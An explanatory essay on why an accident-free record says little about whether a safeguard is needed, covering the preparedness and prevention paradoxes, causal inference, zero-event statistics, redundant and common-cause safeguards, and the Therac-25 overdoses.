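# How to tell whether a working safeguard is needed, and how to decide about removing it

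## What is the problem with judging a safeguard that has worked?

A safeguard is a device, rule or practice people use to prevent a specified harm. Machine guards, vaccination programmes and limits on what banks may lend are all safeguards. Each takes money or effort to keep, so people eventually ask whether they can remove it. That question is hard to answer from experience, because a working safeguard prevents the harm that would be the most obvious evidence that it is needed.

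A hypothetical factory has a press that stamps sheet metal, fitted with an interlock, a device that stops the machine when a hand is inside. The interlock slows every cycle a little, sometimes halts the press for no reason, and takes a technician's time to test. No one has been injured in ten years, so a manager proposes removing it.

The manager may be right. Perhaps a mechanical feeder now loads the sheets and nobody has any reason to reach in. But the injury log would also be blank if operators reached in most weeks to free a jam and only the interlock kept them from losing fingers.

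### Four cases, three of them quiet

A safeguard is *needed* if the harm would be materially more frequent or worse without it. The interlock may or may not be needed, and it may or may not be on the press, which gives four cases.

| | Press with the interlock | Press without the interlock |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock needed | No injuries | Injuries, sooner or later |
| Interlock not needed | No injuries | No injuries |

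Three of the four cases produce the same empty injury log. Only a factory that needs an interlock and lacks one will record injuries, and even there the first may take a while to happen. The manager's ten years all fall in the left-hand column, where neither cell has injuries. If the interlock never fails, the log will stay empty for another ten years whether or not the factory needs it.

The manager wants a *counterfactual comparison* between what happened with the safeguard and what would have happened without it. The factory's history shows only what happened with it.

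Injuries are also different from *demands*, which are occasions on which the safeguard has to act. Here, a demand is a hand in the press as the ram is about to come down. An injury log doesn't count demands, so a decade with no recorded injuries could mean that there were no demands, or that there were many and the interlock met them all. It could also mean that something else prevented an injury each time, such as a second guard or an operator's quick reflexes. The log could be blank even if the interlock had been disabled for years because someone tired of false stops had cut its wires.

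The table assumes that a needed safeguard prevents all harm. Real safeguards are imperfect, so some harm may occur even when one is needed, and people can then take that harm as evidence that the safeguard doesn't work. Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about scientific scepticism, raises this problem in The NESS's *How To Prove Prevention Works* (2024), using school closures during the Covid-19 pandemic as an example. People died while the schools were shut, but we cannot tell from the death toll alone whether more would have died had they stayed open, just as the manager cannot tell from a blank log what to do.

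### The names in use

Writers have several names for this difficulty, and they do not all mean the same thing by them.

In the *preparedness paradox*, people prepare well, little harm follows, and they wrongly conclude from this that there was little danger. In the table, they are in the top left cell but believe they are in the bottom left one. The manager makes this mistake if the operators do reach into the press.

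The phrase is older than this meaning. General Omar Bradley, then Chief of Staff of the US Army, used it in July 1949 to describe a budget problem, as recorded in the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Easement for Construction of Toll Crossing of San Francisco Bay* (1949). A country that spends more on its forces each year than it can afford may bankrupt itself, and one that spends too little will not have an army ready when it wants one. Time magazine reported a similar speech in Boston, in which he said that there was a limit to what the United States could invest in its own security. Bradley's paradox does not involve anyone misreading anything, and a reader who meets the phrase in older military writing should expect his sense of it.

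The economist Alex Tabarrok describes a related idea, the *prophet's paradox*, in a paper on pandemic policy that the journal *Public Choice* published online in April 2025. He writes that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards, in a passage reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox*. Everyone blames the captain of the Titanic for hitting the iceberg, he notes, and he asks how much credit the captain would have had for missing it. His other example came from a critic of the paper, who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion and skin cancer as exaggerated because the predicted disaster never arrived. Tabarrok answers that one reason it never arrived was the Montreal Protocol, the treaty under which countries cut their use of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

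The critic's remark is a clear example of the preparedness paradox. Tabarrok adds that the person who gave the warning can lose credibility and be less likely to get a hearing next time, so one success can make the next one harder. He argues this from examples, and it is plausible, but one would have to measure how much trust people lose after a successful warning.

A *self-defeating prophecy* is a prediction that leads people to prevent what it predicts. Such a prediction need not involve any error, but people make one if they then declare it false because the outcome was different. The philosopher Maarten Boudry discusses an example in his spring 2020 essay, *Successful containment of coronavirus means we will learn less about it*. On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London published a model of the epidemic in Britain. It projected about half a million deaths if the virus spread unchecked,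 and about 250,000 with the best mix of milder measures, which was roughly the government's policy at the time. Within days the government replaced that policy with a much stricter one. Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, then lowered his forecast of the death toll, and sceptics said he had admitted being wrong. Ferguson replied that he had lowered it because of the new measures, and that his estimate for a Britain without them had not changed.

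In such disputes, Boudry says, a critic of the lockdown should consider how many people would have died without it and leave the actual toll out of the argument. He applies the same rule to people who cited the low death rates among patients in South Korea and Singapore as proof that the disease was mild. Those countries had tested widely and acted early, which kept their hospitals from filling up, and a patient's chance of survival depends partly on whether a ventilator is free. Using their figures to judge how dangerous the virus is resembles judging how dangerous presses are by studying only presses with interlocks.

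The rule is correct, but it only identifies the quantity to argue about and doesn't supply its value. In the British case the value came from a model, and Boudry grants that a faulty assumption could have made the model's estimate wrong. A forecaster who had exaggerated wildly could give the same defence as Ferguson, in the same words.

### Rose's paradox is a different one

The term *prevention paradox* causes the most confusion. During the pandemic, many people used it for the misreading of success described above, but it originally meant that a measure that does a great deal for a population may do very little for each person who takes part. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose introduced the term in *Strategy of prevention* (1981), writing about heart disease.

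Suppose a measure cuts a yearly risk from two in 10,000 to one in 10,000, and ten million people adopt it. It prevents a thousand cases a year, but each participant has only a one in 10,000 chance of benefiting in a given year. Doctors express this as the number needed to treat, which is how many people must take a measure for one of them to benefit. Here it is 10,000. As *Prevention, precision prevention and precision medicine* explains, that number depends on how well the measure works and how common the harm is. It falls when the harm is more common, which is why treating only people at high risk looks much more efficient. But the larger group at low risk can together account for more cases, so a programme limited to people at high risk can miss most of the disease.

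People who accept this in principle can quickly forget it. In *Revisiting the paradox of preventive medicine*, Stephen John recalls a prominent epidemiologist who gave a talk praising Rose's reasoning, then complained afterwards that the police had fined a friend of his for driving "just over 80" on the motorway when there were boy racers to worry about. The reasoning he had just praised explains why the police should bother with drivers like his friend. John thinks the complaint wasn't simply irrational, because people have moral reasons both to help those in most danger and to do the most good overall, and the two sometimes conflict.

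Better information resolves the preparedness paradox, but even perfect information doesn't resolve Rose's. A manager who sees a reliable count of the hands that the interlock has saved will no longer misjudge it. A driver who knows exactly how many lives seat belts save, however, still has only a slight chance of being saved by one on any given trip.

Part of the confusion comes from vaccination, where both things happen at once. In *Präventionsparadox*, an entry in a German public health glossary, Peter Franzkowiak applies Rose's term to vaccines but notes that it has a different meaning there. When most people accept a vaccine, cases fall, the public forgets the disease, and the rare side effects begin to look worse than the illness. People then lose confidence in the vaccine and fewer get it, until an outbreak perhaps pushes uptake up again.

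### The rock that keeps tigers away

Besides dismissing a safeguard too quickly as useless, people can make the opposite mistake of concluding that it works just because the harm is absent. Novella illustrates this with a version of an old joke about a charm against tigers, from the television cartoon *The Simpsons*. Homer Simpson sees no bears in the street and concludes that the town's new Bear Patrol must be working. His daughter Lisa picks up a rock and says that by the same logic it keeps tigers away, since there are no tigers around.

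Homer and the factory manager both observe that nothing bad has happened. Homer infers that the safeguard works and the manager infers that it is unnecessary, but the observation supports neither conclusion. Novella notes that doomsday cults have long exploited this ambiguity. When the predicted day passes and the world is still there, the group can claim that its faith prevented the end, and go on recruiting. Ferguson's reply to the sceptics has the same form, as did the quarrel over whether fixing the year-2000 computer bug had been worth the money.

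An absence of incidents can't distinguish a needed safeguard from an unneeded one, so we need other evidence. Novella suggests asking about the mechanism, and he points out that the rock fails twice, because it has no means of repelling tigers and there were none nearby to repel. The less plausible the mechanism, the more direct evidence a claim of prevention needs. An interlock has a plausible mechanism, since cutting the power to a press would save a hand inside it. But this doesn't show whether people put their hands into this particular press.

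So the manager deserves a fair hearing. If the mechanical feeder really has ended all reaching in, the factory is paying every day for an interlock that prevents no injuries. Ten years without an injury is no better an argument for keeping the interlock than for removing it, because the record could look the same whether the interlock prevented injuries or there were none to prevent.

### Why the decision is lopsided

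The cost of the interlock is easier to see than its benefit. The manager can look up the output lost to false stops and the technician's hours in the factory's accounts. The benefit, if there is one, is that some people were not injured, and nobody can identify them.

Israel's 2013 polio campaign is an example involving real parents. Inspectors found wild poliovirus in the country's sewage, though no child had fallen ill, most likely because vaccination coverage was already high. In the terms used here, the sewage samples were evidence of demands, and the safeguard was meeting them. The health ministry asked parents to bring in children who had already had the injected vaccine, made from killed virus, for an oral one made from weakened live virus. Israel had dropped the oral vaccine from its routine schedule in 2004 because it can cause paralysis. This happens roughly once in every 2.6 to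 7 million doses, and less often in children who have had the injection first.

For *Between individualism and social solidarity in vaccination policy*, Boas, Rosenthal and Davidovitch (2016) conducted 16 interviews about the campaign with officials, health workers, journalists and parents. One public health physician told them that a single case of polio would have made persuasion much easier, and that succeeding at eradication is "shooting yourself in the leg". Another said that people exaggerated the vaccine's risk and had little idea of the disease's. Rose's paradox also applied, since the children had little to gain and the main purpose was to protect others. About three quarters of those eligible took the vaccine. We can't tell from 16 interviews how much each reason mattered among the rest, and several interviewees put more weight on distrust of the state than on misjudgement of risk.

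Tabarrok thinks the same imbalance shapes what governments do. The abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Pandemic Preparation Without Romance* (2025) lists short-sighted voters and fear of blame among the ordinary incentives that left the United States badly prepared for Covid-19. Stockpiles are easily neglected because a mask in a warehouse costs money every year and does nothing visible until a pandemic comes. Conversable Economist's *Prepping for the next pandemic* (2025) uses warehouses of rotting N95 masks to symbolize American unpreparedness. Tabarrok also cites the British Covid inquiry, which found that planners had concentrated on coping with a disease's impact rather than on stopping its spread. That fits his view that politicians are rewarded for handling emergencies rather than avoiding them, although planners may simply have doubted that they could stop a pandemic.

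Fear of blame, however, can lead a manager to keep a safeguard. If an operator loses a finger after the interlock comes off, everyone will know who signed the order, but no single event will reveal the waste of keeping a useless interlock for another twenty years. A cautious manager may therefore keep it for reasons that have little to do with safety. This fear is weaker if the manager expects to have left before any injury happens. The savings begin the day the interlock comes off, while an injury may not happen until a successor is in charge.

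## Why does a record without accidents say so little?

The factory's log can't show how many people the press would have injured without its interlock. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. He assigns every *unit*, which may be a person, a machine or a plot of land, two potential outcomes, one with a treatment and one without it. The effect of the treatment on the unit is the difference between these outcomes. We can observe only one of them, so we can never observe the effect.

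The press caused no injuries in ten years with the interlock in place. If it would also have caused none without the interlock, the interlock prevented no injuries, but if it would have caused three, the interlock prevented three.

People still learn about causes, but Holland points out that they rely on assumptions they usually can't test. Someone who flicks a light switch learns what it does by comparing the room before and after, which works if the light would otherwise have stayed as it was. If the light had been flickering all evening, one flick would prove little. When researchers can't determine the effect on a single unit, they can estimate an average effect across many. For example, a school authority can assign pupils at random to a new reading programme or the old one, so that the groups are alike, and compare their scores. Both methods require observing an outcome without the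 treatment, which the manager has never done.

### When every press has an interlock

Suppose the manager collects injury logs from five thousand factories, all of which have interlocks on their presses because the law requires them. If every log is blank, the manager has far more data but still no presses without interlocks to compare them with.

These logs do not meet a condition that statisticians call *positivity*, which requires every kind of unit in a study to have some chance of getting the treatment and some chance of going without it. In an example from the textbook *Causal Inference* (2024), investigators studying how heart transplants affect survival assign every patient to the same treatment. They could not calculate the effect, however many patients they enrolled. The book calls an effect *nonidentifiable* when the data are compatible with several values of it. Five thousand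 blank logs are compatible with a flawless interlock having prevented thousands of injuries or none.

More data helps if the comparison group exists but the survey missed it by chance. If one factory in a hundred has no interlock, a survey of thirty factories will probably miss them all, while a survey of three thousand will find some. Zivich, Cole and Westreich (2022), in *Positivity*, call this a *stochastic* violation. They call a violation *deterministic* when the units could not have gone without the treatment, and no sample is large enough to fix that. *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Stochastic Positivity Issues* (2025) gives illegality as one cause of a deterministic violation, which fits a safeguard required by law. Both kinds of violation can leave the same empty column in a table of results, so an analyst needs outside knowledge to tell them apart.

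Even when the law requires an interlock, it is meaningful to ask what would happen without it. *Toward New Directions in Human Biology* describes a causal effect as undefined when the exposure is impossible, such as a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus. A technician could still remove the interlock, so there is a fact about what would happen next, but it can't be learned from the existing logs.

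An analyst facing a deterministic violation can study a narrower population in which some units go without the treatment, report a range of possible effects, or fill the gap with a model, as the Imperial College team did when it projected British deaths in an unchecked epidemic. Zivich and colleagues note that if nobody goes without the treatment, the data alone identify only the *natural course*, the average outcome under the treatments that people actually received. For the press, the natural course is the injury rate with interlocks on, which the manager already had.

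### What ten quiet years do to a belief

Real interlocks sometimes fail, so even a record made entirely with the interlock in place carries a little information. We can calculate how little with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

Suppose the manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the press needs its interlock. Without the interlock, operators would suffer an average of one injury every ten years if the press needs it, and one every thousand years if it doesn't. In both cases the interlock prevents 95% of those injuries. These figures are invented.

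With the interlock on, a press that needs it would therefore cause 0.005 injuries a year, or 0.05 in ten years. If injuries strike at random at a steady rate, the chance of seeing none in ten years is e^(−0.05), which is 0.951. For a press that doesn't need the interlock, the chance is 0.9995. Bayes' rule weighs each chance by the belief the manager started with:

(0.5 × 0.951) / (0.5 × 0.951 + 0.5 × 0.9995) = 0.488

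So ten quiet years should lower the manager's belief from 50% to 48.8%. The same calculation for other quiet periods gives the following.

| Record with no injuries | Chance if needed | Chance if not needed | Belief that it is needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years with the interlock | 0.951 | 0.9995 | 48.8% |
| 100 years with the interlock | 0.607 | 0.995 | 37.9% |
| 200 years with the interlock | 0.368 | 0.990 | 27.1% |
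| 10 years without the interlock | 0.368 | 0.990 | 27.1% |

The interlock stops 95% of injuries, so 200 years without an injury while it is in place provide only as much evidence as ten such years without it. If it stopped 99%, the manager would need 1,000 years. If it stopped all of them, the belief would stay at 50% however many years passed without an injury.

If an interlock really is useless, its manager would need nearly six hundred years without an accident to bring the belief that it is needed down to 5% while it stays on, compared with thirty years with it off.

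The log also does little to settle a disagreement about whether the press needs its interlock. A safety officer who began 90% sure that it does would still be 89.5% sure after ten years without an accident, and a sceptic who began at 10% would be at 9.6%. Their views would not get noticeably closer even if the log stayed free of accidents for the rest of their careers.

An injury would be much stronger evidence than a record without accidents. If one operator had been hurt in those ten years despite the interlock, someone who was 50% sure the press needed it should become about 99% sure, because a press that doesn't need an interlock would hardly ever hurt anyone with one fitted. People who take such an injury as proof that the interlock is worthless may be drawing the opposite of the right conclusion.

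But that conclusion depends on the manager knowing that the interlock stops 95% of injuries, and a technician may have cut its wires years ago. We would expect one injury every two hundred years from a dangerous press with a good interlock, but also from a fairly safe press whose interlock does nothing. Even an endless injury log would show only how many injuries get through, which depends on both how dangerous the press is and how well the interlock works. To separate the two, the manager needs evidence from outside the log.

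### How much can zero rule out?

The Bayesian calculation needs a starting belief, and the manager and the safety officer may not agree on one. With an older shortcut, they can skip that step and work out how high the injury rate could be before a record with no injuries would be surprising.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published the method in 1983 in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* If a complication has a probability p in each operation, the chance of n operations without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, so people call it the *rule of three*. After 100 operations without a death, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk of death is about 3%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule for series of more than 30 patients in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). They thought surgeons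 needed the reminder because some were claiming to have no deaths or even no complications during the boom in keyhole surgery.

The same arithmetic works for years. Ten years without an injury put the upper limit, at the usual 95% confidence level, at 0.3 injuries a year with the interlock on. If the interlock prevents 95% of injuries, the limit without it is twenty times higher, at six a year. The manager's record is therefore compatible with a press that would injure someone every two months if the interlock were removed.

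Six a year is an upper limit and shouldn't be used as a forecast. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that a cautious upper limit can backfire when used in later predictions or decisions, and recommends using everything one knows to form a starting belief instead. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining several such limits compounds the pessimism. A factory that added up the limits for all its machines could greatly overestimate how many accidents to expect.

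By the same rule, the manager would need 3,000 injury-free years of operation without an interlock, perhaps spread over many similar presses, to show with 95% confidence that a press without one injures fewer than one person in a thousand years. If the presses had interlocks that stop 95% of injuries, it would take 60,000 injury-free years to support the same claim about a press without one.

Aircraft engineers faced an extreme form of this problem when they began to rely on software. A common requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this requirement is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that just met it would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years.

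They then asked what an observer who knew nothing else about a program should conclude after it had run for some time without failing. On their model, a program that has run for time t₀ without failing has a t₀/(t₀ + t) chance of running for a further time t without failing. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has an even chance of running another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion more hours, the observer would have to watch it run for a billion hours without failure, which is more than 100,000 years. By the same reasoning, someone who knew only that the press had gone ten years without an accident should give it only an even chance of another ten, with the interlock still on.

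An observer who starts with good reasons for confidence can be more confident than the record alone would justify, but most of that confidence then comes from those reasons. In an example from Littlewood and Strigini, someone tests a program for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that it has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. That person essentially has to believe this before the test starts. A good track record for the method used to build the program adds less than one might hope. If the method has succeeded ten times out of ten, an observer who began with no opinion should put the chance of an eleventh success at 11 in 12.

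Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They calculated how long testers would have to wait to see a single failure. If a system has a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the expected wait is over a million years when testing one copy, and 114 years when testing 10,000. They add that such systems are usually too expensive to test more than ten copies.

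The British Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depends on its software to fly, even though the authority's head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that it could not fully verify that software. *Design for Validation* quotes Perry and suggests that the certification was premature.

Both 1993 papers also consider evidence from a program's internal structure, but neither finds that it makes up for what testing can't show. The amount of testing needed depends on the system. Butler and Finelli calculate that if a program received only one input a month, and testers could run each input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough, though they warn that slow systems usually take longer to test. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the question and said that their basic message still held, but that they had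 never set a fixed numerical limit. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, so the doubt was now whether the simulation was faithful and whether the test could detect a wrong answer.

An interlock is more like the slow program than the flight computer, because it rarely has to act and is easy to test quickly. A technician could push a dummy hand into the press 3,000 times. If the interlock stopped the ram every time, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about one in a thousand. The manager would learn a lot about the interlock from this test, but nothing about how often operators put their hands in the press.

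### Records from before the safeguard

The factory may have logs from before the interlock, which record how the press ran without it. These can at first be decisive. If the press injured two people in the ten years before the interlock, then on the invented figures a 50% belief that the interlock is needed should rise above 99.9%. Thirty years without an injury before the interlock would be much weaker evidence, but would still lower that belief from 50% to about 5%.

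To use old logs for a decision today, the manager has to assume that the press without an interlock would be as dangerous now as it was then. Holland calls this assumption *temporal stability*, and it becomes less plausible each year. A mechanical feeder may since have removed the reason to reach in, or a faster motor may have left less time to pull a hand out. If the manager thinks such changes could have raised or lowered the danger tenfold, an old rate of 0.2 injuries a year could now be anything from 0.02 to 2, which may be too wide a range to guide the decision.

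Holland also requires *causal transience*, meaning that the earlier condition must leave no lasting effect on the unit. Operators who worked before the interlock knew that the press could crush a hand, and knew how to avoid it. Those who have only worked with the interlock may have learned to reach in and rely on it to stop the ram. If it were removed, their habit could make the injury rate higher than it was before anyone installed it. *Causal Inference* sets similar conditions for comparing one person with and without a treatment at different times, and considers the assumption of no carry-over implausible for the kinds of treatment it covers.

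Logs from before a safeguard was installed may mislead even when they are recent. A factory that bought its interlock after two injuries in one bad winter would probably have had fewer the next year anyway, so the months just before the purchase exaggerate the danger. Logs from another factory can be current, but the two factories may not be alike. Littlewood and Strigini note that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

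### When is it really impossible to tell?

A blank injury log tells us almost nothing about whether a safeguard is needed when four conditions hold together:

- every comparable unit has the safeguard, and no usable record survives from before it;
- the safeguard stops nearly all the harm;
- the harm would be rare even without it;
- nobody records demands.

Together, the middle two mean that even if the safeguard is needed, we would expect far less than one injury to get past it during the whole record. In the manager's ten years, the expected number was 0.05. If it had been three, the chance of a blank log would have been only 5%, and a blank log would have been real evidence that the interlock wasn't needed. If the safeguard stops all the harm, the log will be blank however common the harm would otherwise be.

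Each line below changes only one condition in the press example, and each change makes ten years without an accident more informative.

| Change | Belief that the interlock is needed, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| None | 48.8% |
| The interlock stops 50% of injuries instead of 95% | 37.9% |
| A press that needs an interlock would injure one person a year without it, instead of one a decade | 37.8% |
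| The interlock logs every demand, and the log shows none | 27.1% |
| A matching press without an interlock also has ten quiet years | 26.1% |

Pooling records has much the same effect as making the harm more common. A thousand presses that need their interlocks would have about 50 injuries between them in ten years, even with the interlocks on, while a thousand that don't need them would probably have one or none. A national regulator could therefore learn from injury statistics whether the interlocks are needed, which no single factory could, provided the regulator knew from other evidence what share of injuries the interlocks stop.

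Logging demands is the only one of these changes the manager can make without putting anyone in more danger. If every demand would otherwise cause an injury, the log recovers all the information lost by preventing those injuries, and a single recorded demand in ten years would raise the manager's belief that the interlock is needed from 50% to about 97%. The manager could also take the interlock off a few presses and compare them with the rest, but if the interlock is needed, the evidence would come from injuries to the operators of those presses.

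## Can a safeguard be needed if others would have caught the same failure?

Most dangerous machines have several safeguards, and sometimes two or more of them can each stop the same failure. Suppose a press has two perfect interlocks and an operator reaches in. If either interlock had been missing, the other would have stopped the ram. A manager who asks of each interlock whether the operator would have been hurt without it will therefore answer no both times, and might remove both. The ram would then crush the hand of the next operator who reached in.

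Both answers were true, but each assumed the other interlock would stay. Even if a manager could get around the fundamental problem of causal inference and see what would have happened without A, they would have to ask again whether B was needed once A was gone.

### Did the catch save the window?

In a puzzle the philosopher Michael McDermott published in 1995, a fielder catches a cricket ball flying towards a window, but a brick wall behind the fielder would have stopped the ball anyway. He found that most people first say the catch didn't save the window, then change their minds when reminded that the fielder and the wall together kept the ball out, and that the ball never reached the wall. John Collins, who called such cases *preemptive prevention* in a 2000 paper, replaced the wall with a second fielder. The first catch then seems to deserve more credit, because it is easier to imagine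 a fielder dropping the ball than a wall letting it through.

On the simplest theory of causation, one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Hitchcock (2007), in *Prevention, Preemption, and the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, gives a standard counterexample. Assassin poisons a victim's coffee, and Backup would have poisoned it if Assassin hadn't. The victim would have died either way, but we still judge that Assassin's poison caused the death.

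One repair is to apply the same test while holding the backup idle, as it actually was. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a definition of this kind, which lets us keep some facts as they were while we change the supposed cause. For the cricket ball, let C be 1 if the fielder catches it, W be 1 if the wall stops it, and B be 1 if the window breaks:

W = 1 − C

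B = (1 − C) × (1 − W)

In fact C was 1, so W and B were 0. If we set C to 0 and let W and B change accordingly, W becomes 1 and the window survives, so the catch made no difference. But if we set C to 0 and hold W at 0, because the wall didn't in fact stop anything, the window breaks, so on this test the catch saved it.

The answer depends on how we describe the wall. If W means only that the wall was standing, then W was 1 all along. Holding W at 1 keeps the window safe even without the catch, so the catch does not count as a cause of its safety. Hitchcock admits that choosing an appropriate model is "more a matter of art than science". He also suspects that no single coherent concept underlies our judgements about what caused what.

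The case is different when two interlocks cut the power at the same instant, because both act. Under the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, the pair is the cause of the operator's escape, and each interlock is part of that cause. Schaffer describes a disagreement over such cases between individualists, who count each factor as a cause, and collectivists, who count only the combined factors as a cause.

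A safety engineer can use each of these answers. The simple test correctly predicts what removing one interlock would do, provided that everything else stays and works. The test with idle backups identifies which device caught the failure on a given day, but it is a bad guide to what to keep because it ignores the value of having a backup ready. Collectivism is a reason not to judge devices one at a time, but it doesn't determine how many the press needs. Collins's comparison is perhaps the most useful, because an engineer can measure how likely the backup is to fail.

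### Three safeguards on one press

Suppose, using invented figures, that a press would injure its operator once a year if it had no safeguards. It has three: a gate that closes before the ram falls, a control that works only while the operator has both hands on its buttons, and an interlock. Each stops 90% of the potential accidents that reach it, and they fail independently, so the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails.

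The gate acts first, then the two-hand control, then the interlock. One potential accident in a thousand gets past all three.

| Safeguard | Potential accidents stopped per year | Share that would have become accidents without it | Accidents prevented per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 0.9 | 1% | 0.009 |
| Two-hand control | 0.09 | 10% | 0.009 |
| Interlock | 0.009 | 100% | 0.009 |

The gate stops a hundred times as many potential accidents as the interlock, yet removing either would do the same damage. The other two safeguards would have stopped nearly everything the gate stops. The interlock rarely acts, but when it does, no other safeguard is left to prevent the accident. A log of demands on the interlock would probably stay empty for decades, but the manager could not conclude from this that the interlock was useless, or that it would stay idle if the gate were removed.

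The third column shows the *probability of necessity*, the chance that an outcome would have been different without its cause. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) points out that data alone can't identify this probability. We can calculate it here only because we assumed a failure rate for each safeguard and assumed that the failures are independent.

Now suppose the manager starts removing safeguards. The order makes no difference.

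| Safeguards left | Accidents per year | Average wait for an accident | Chance of ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.001 | 1,000 years | 99% |
| Two | 0.01 | 100 years | 90% |
| One | 0.1 | 10 years | 37% |
| None | 1 | 1 year | less than 0.01% |

Removing one safeguard multiplies the risk by ten, but there is still a 90% chance that nobody will be hurt in the next ten years. The manager would learn little more from ten years without an injury than from the ten years before the removal. If the manager had thought there was a 50% chance that the risk had risen tenfold, those years would lower that estimate to about 48%.

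Imagine that 100 factories with this press follow the seemingly careful rule of removing one safeguard, waiting ten years, and removing another only if nobody has been hurt. About 90 get through the first ten years without an accident, and about 33 also get through the next ten. Those 33 have removed two safeguards in twenty years without an injury, so their managers may feel that experience supports their approach. They then remove the last safeguard, and about 21 of these 33 factories have an accident within a year. If the factories waited only one year after each removal, about 90 of the 100 would go on to remove the last safeguard.

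After the accident, people will probably blame the last removal, since nothing had gone wrong before it. But the earlier removals multiplied the risk as much as the last one did, and accidents were still too rare for anyone to notice the increase. Putting back only the last safeguard would return the press to one accident every ten years.

The manager who wanted to remove one safeguard may still have been right. If an accident costs $1 million in total, removing the first safeguard adds $9,000 a year in expected losses, removing the second adds $90,000 and removing the third adds $900,000. If each safeguard costs $20,000 a year to run, the factory should remove one and keep two. Keeping all three because each one cuts the risk by 90% would mean spending an extra $20,000 a year to avoid $9,000 in expected losses.

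### When one fault defeats them all

This arithmetic holds only if the safeguards fail independently. Real safeguards often share a power supply, a controller, a maintenance crew or a designer's mistaken assumption, so a single cause can disable several of them at once. This is called a *common-cause failure*.

Suppose one controller runs the gate, the two-hand control and the interlock, and a controller fault disables all three on one demand in a hundred. Each safeguard still fails on 10% of demands overall, so a technician testing them separately would get the same results as before. But with all three safeguards, the press now has about 0.0107 accidents a year, more than ten times the rate calculated for independent failures. Adding more devices to the same controller could not bring the rate below 0.01.

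The shared fault also changes how much each safeguard helps. Removing one of the three raises the rate from 0.0107 to 0.0182, which is less than double. If all three always failed on the same demands, the factory could remove any two without raising the rate. But the shared fault makes a safeguard that doesn't depend on the controller much more valuable. Replacing the interlock with a mechanical stop of this kind, even one no more reliable than the interlock, would cut the rate to about 0.0018.

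So a factory can have safeguards it doesn't need and still be far less safe than its managers think. You can't find either problem by counting the safeguards or testing them one at a time.

### The Therac-25

Between June 1985 and January 1987, a radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a government-owned company, made the machines, eleven of which were in use in Canada and the United States.

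The machine treated shallow tumours with a beam of electrons and deeper ones with X-rays, which it made by firing the beam at a target. Leveson explains in *Medical Devices* that X-ray treatment needed a beam current about 100 times greater because a filter absorbed so much of the output. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. If the beam came on at X-ray strength with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could get an enormous dose.

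An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits to monitor the beam and mechanical interlocks to guard against this. Its computer only added convenience to a machine that could work without one. When AECL designed the Therac-25, it gave much of this safety work to the software and decided not to duplicate all the hardware. Leveson and Turner note that other companies were making similar choices, either because they thought hardware backups weren't worth the expense or because they trusted software more. But the computer that moved the Therac-25's turntable also checked its position, so one fault could cause both the positioning and the check to fail.

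The two models also shared some software, including a serious error. Operators often typed "x" for X-ray when they meant "e" for electron, then went back to correct it. If they finished the correction within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets, the software could set the beam for X-rays and the turntable for electrons.

On the Therac-20 this was only a nuisance, because the hardware circuits kept the beam off. At a University of Chicago radiotherapy centre, fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began using the machine, sometimes three times a week, and then gave no trouble for months. According to Leveson and Turner, the centre's physicist, Frank Borger, investigated after the Therac-25 accidents. He found that the students made many mistakes, and that some of the unusual editing sequences they used to correct them triggered the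 same bug. The hardware had been preventing overdoses since the centre acquired the machine, but nobody had known why the fuses were blowing.

The Therac-20's injury record therefore made its software look safer than it was. We don't know how much that record influenced the decision to leave out the interlocks, because Leveson and Turner couldn't get detailed information about AECL's management. But past testing and use did influence AECL's safety analysis of March 1983, which excluded remaining programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. The analysis put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the figure.

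A typical single treatment was about 200 rads (the rad was the unit of radiation dose then in use). The estimates below come from later measurements and reconstructions.

| Date | Hospital | Estimated dose (rads) | What happened to the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1985 | Marietta, Georgia | 15,000–20,000, in one or two doses | Lost a breast and the use of an arm |
| July 1985 | Hamilton, Ontario | 13,000–17,000 | Died of cancer; would have needed a new hip |
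| December 1985 | Yakima, Washington | Unknown | Survived with scarring and minor disability |
| March 1986 | Tyler, Texas | 16,500–25,000 | Died of the overdose five months later |
| April 1986 | Tyler, Texas | About 25,000 | Died of the overdose three weeks later |
| January 1987 | Yakima, Washington | 8,000–10,000 | Died in April of related complications |

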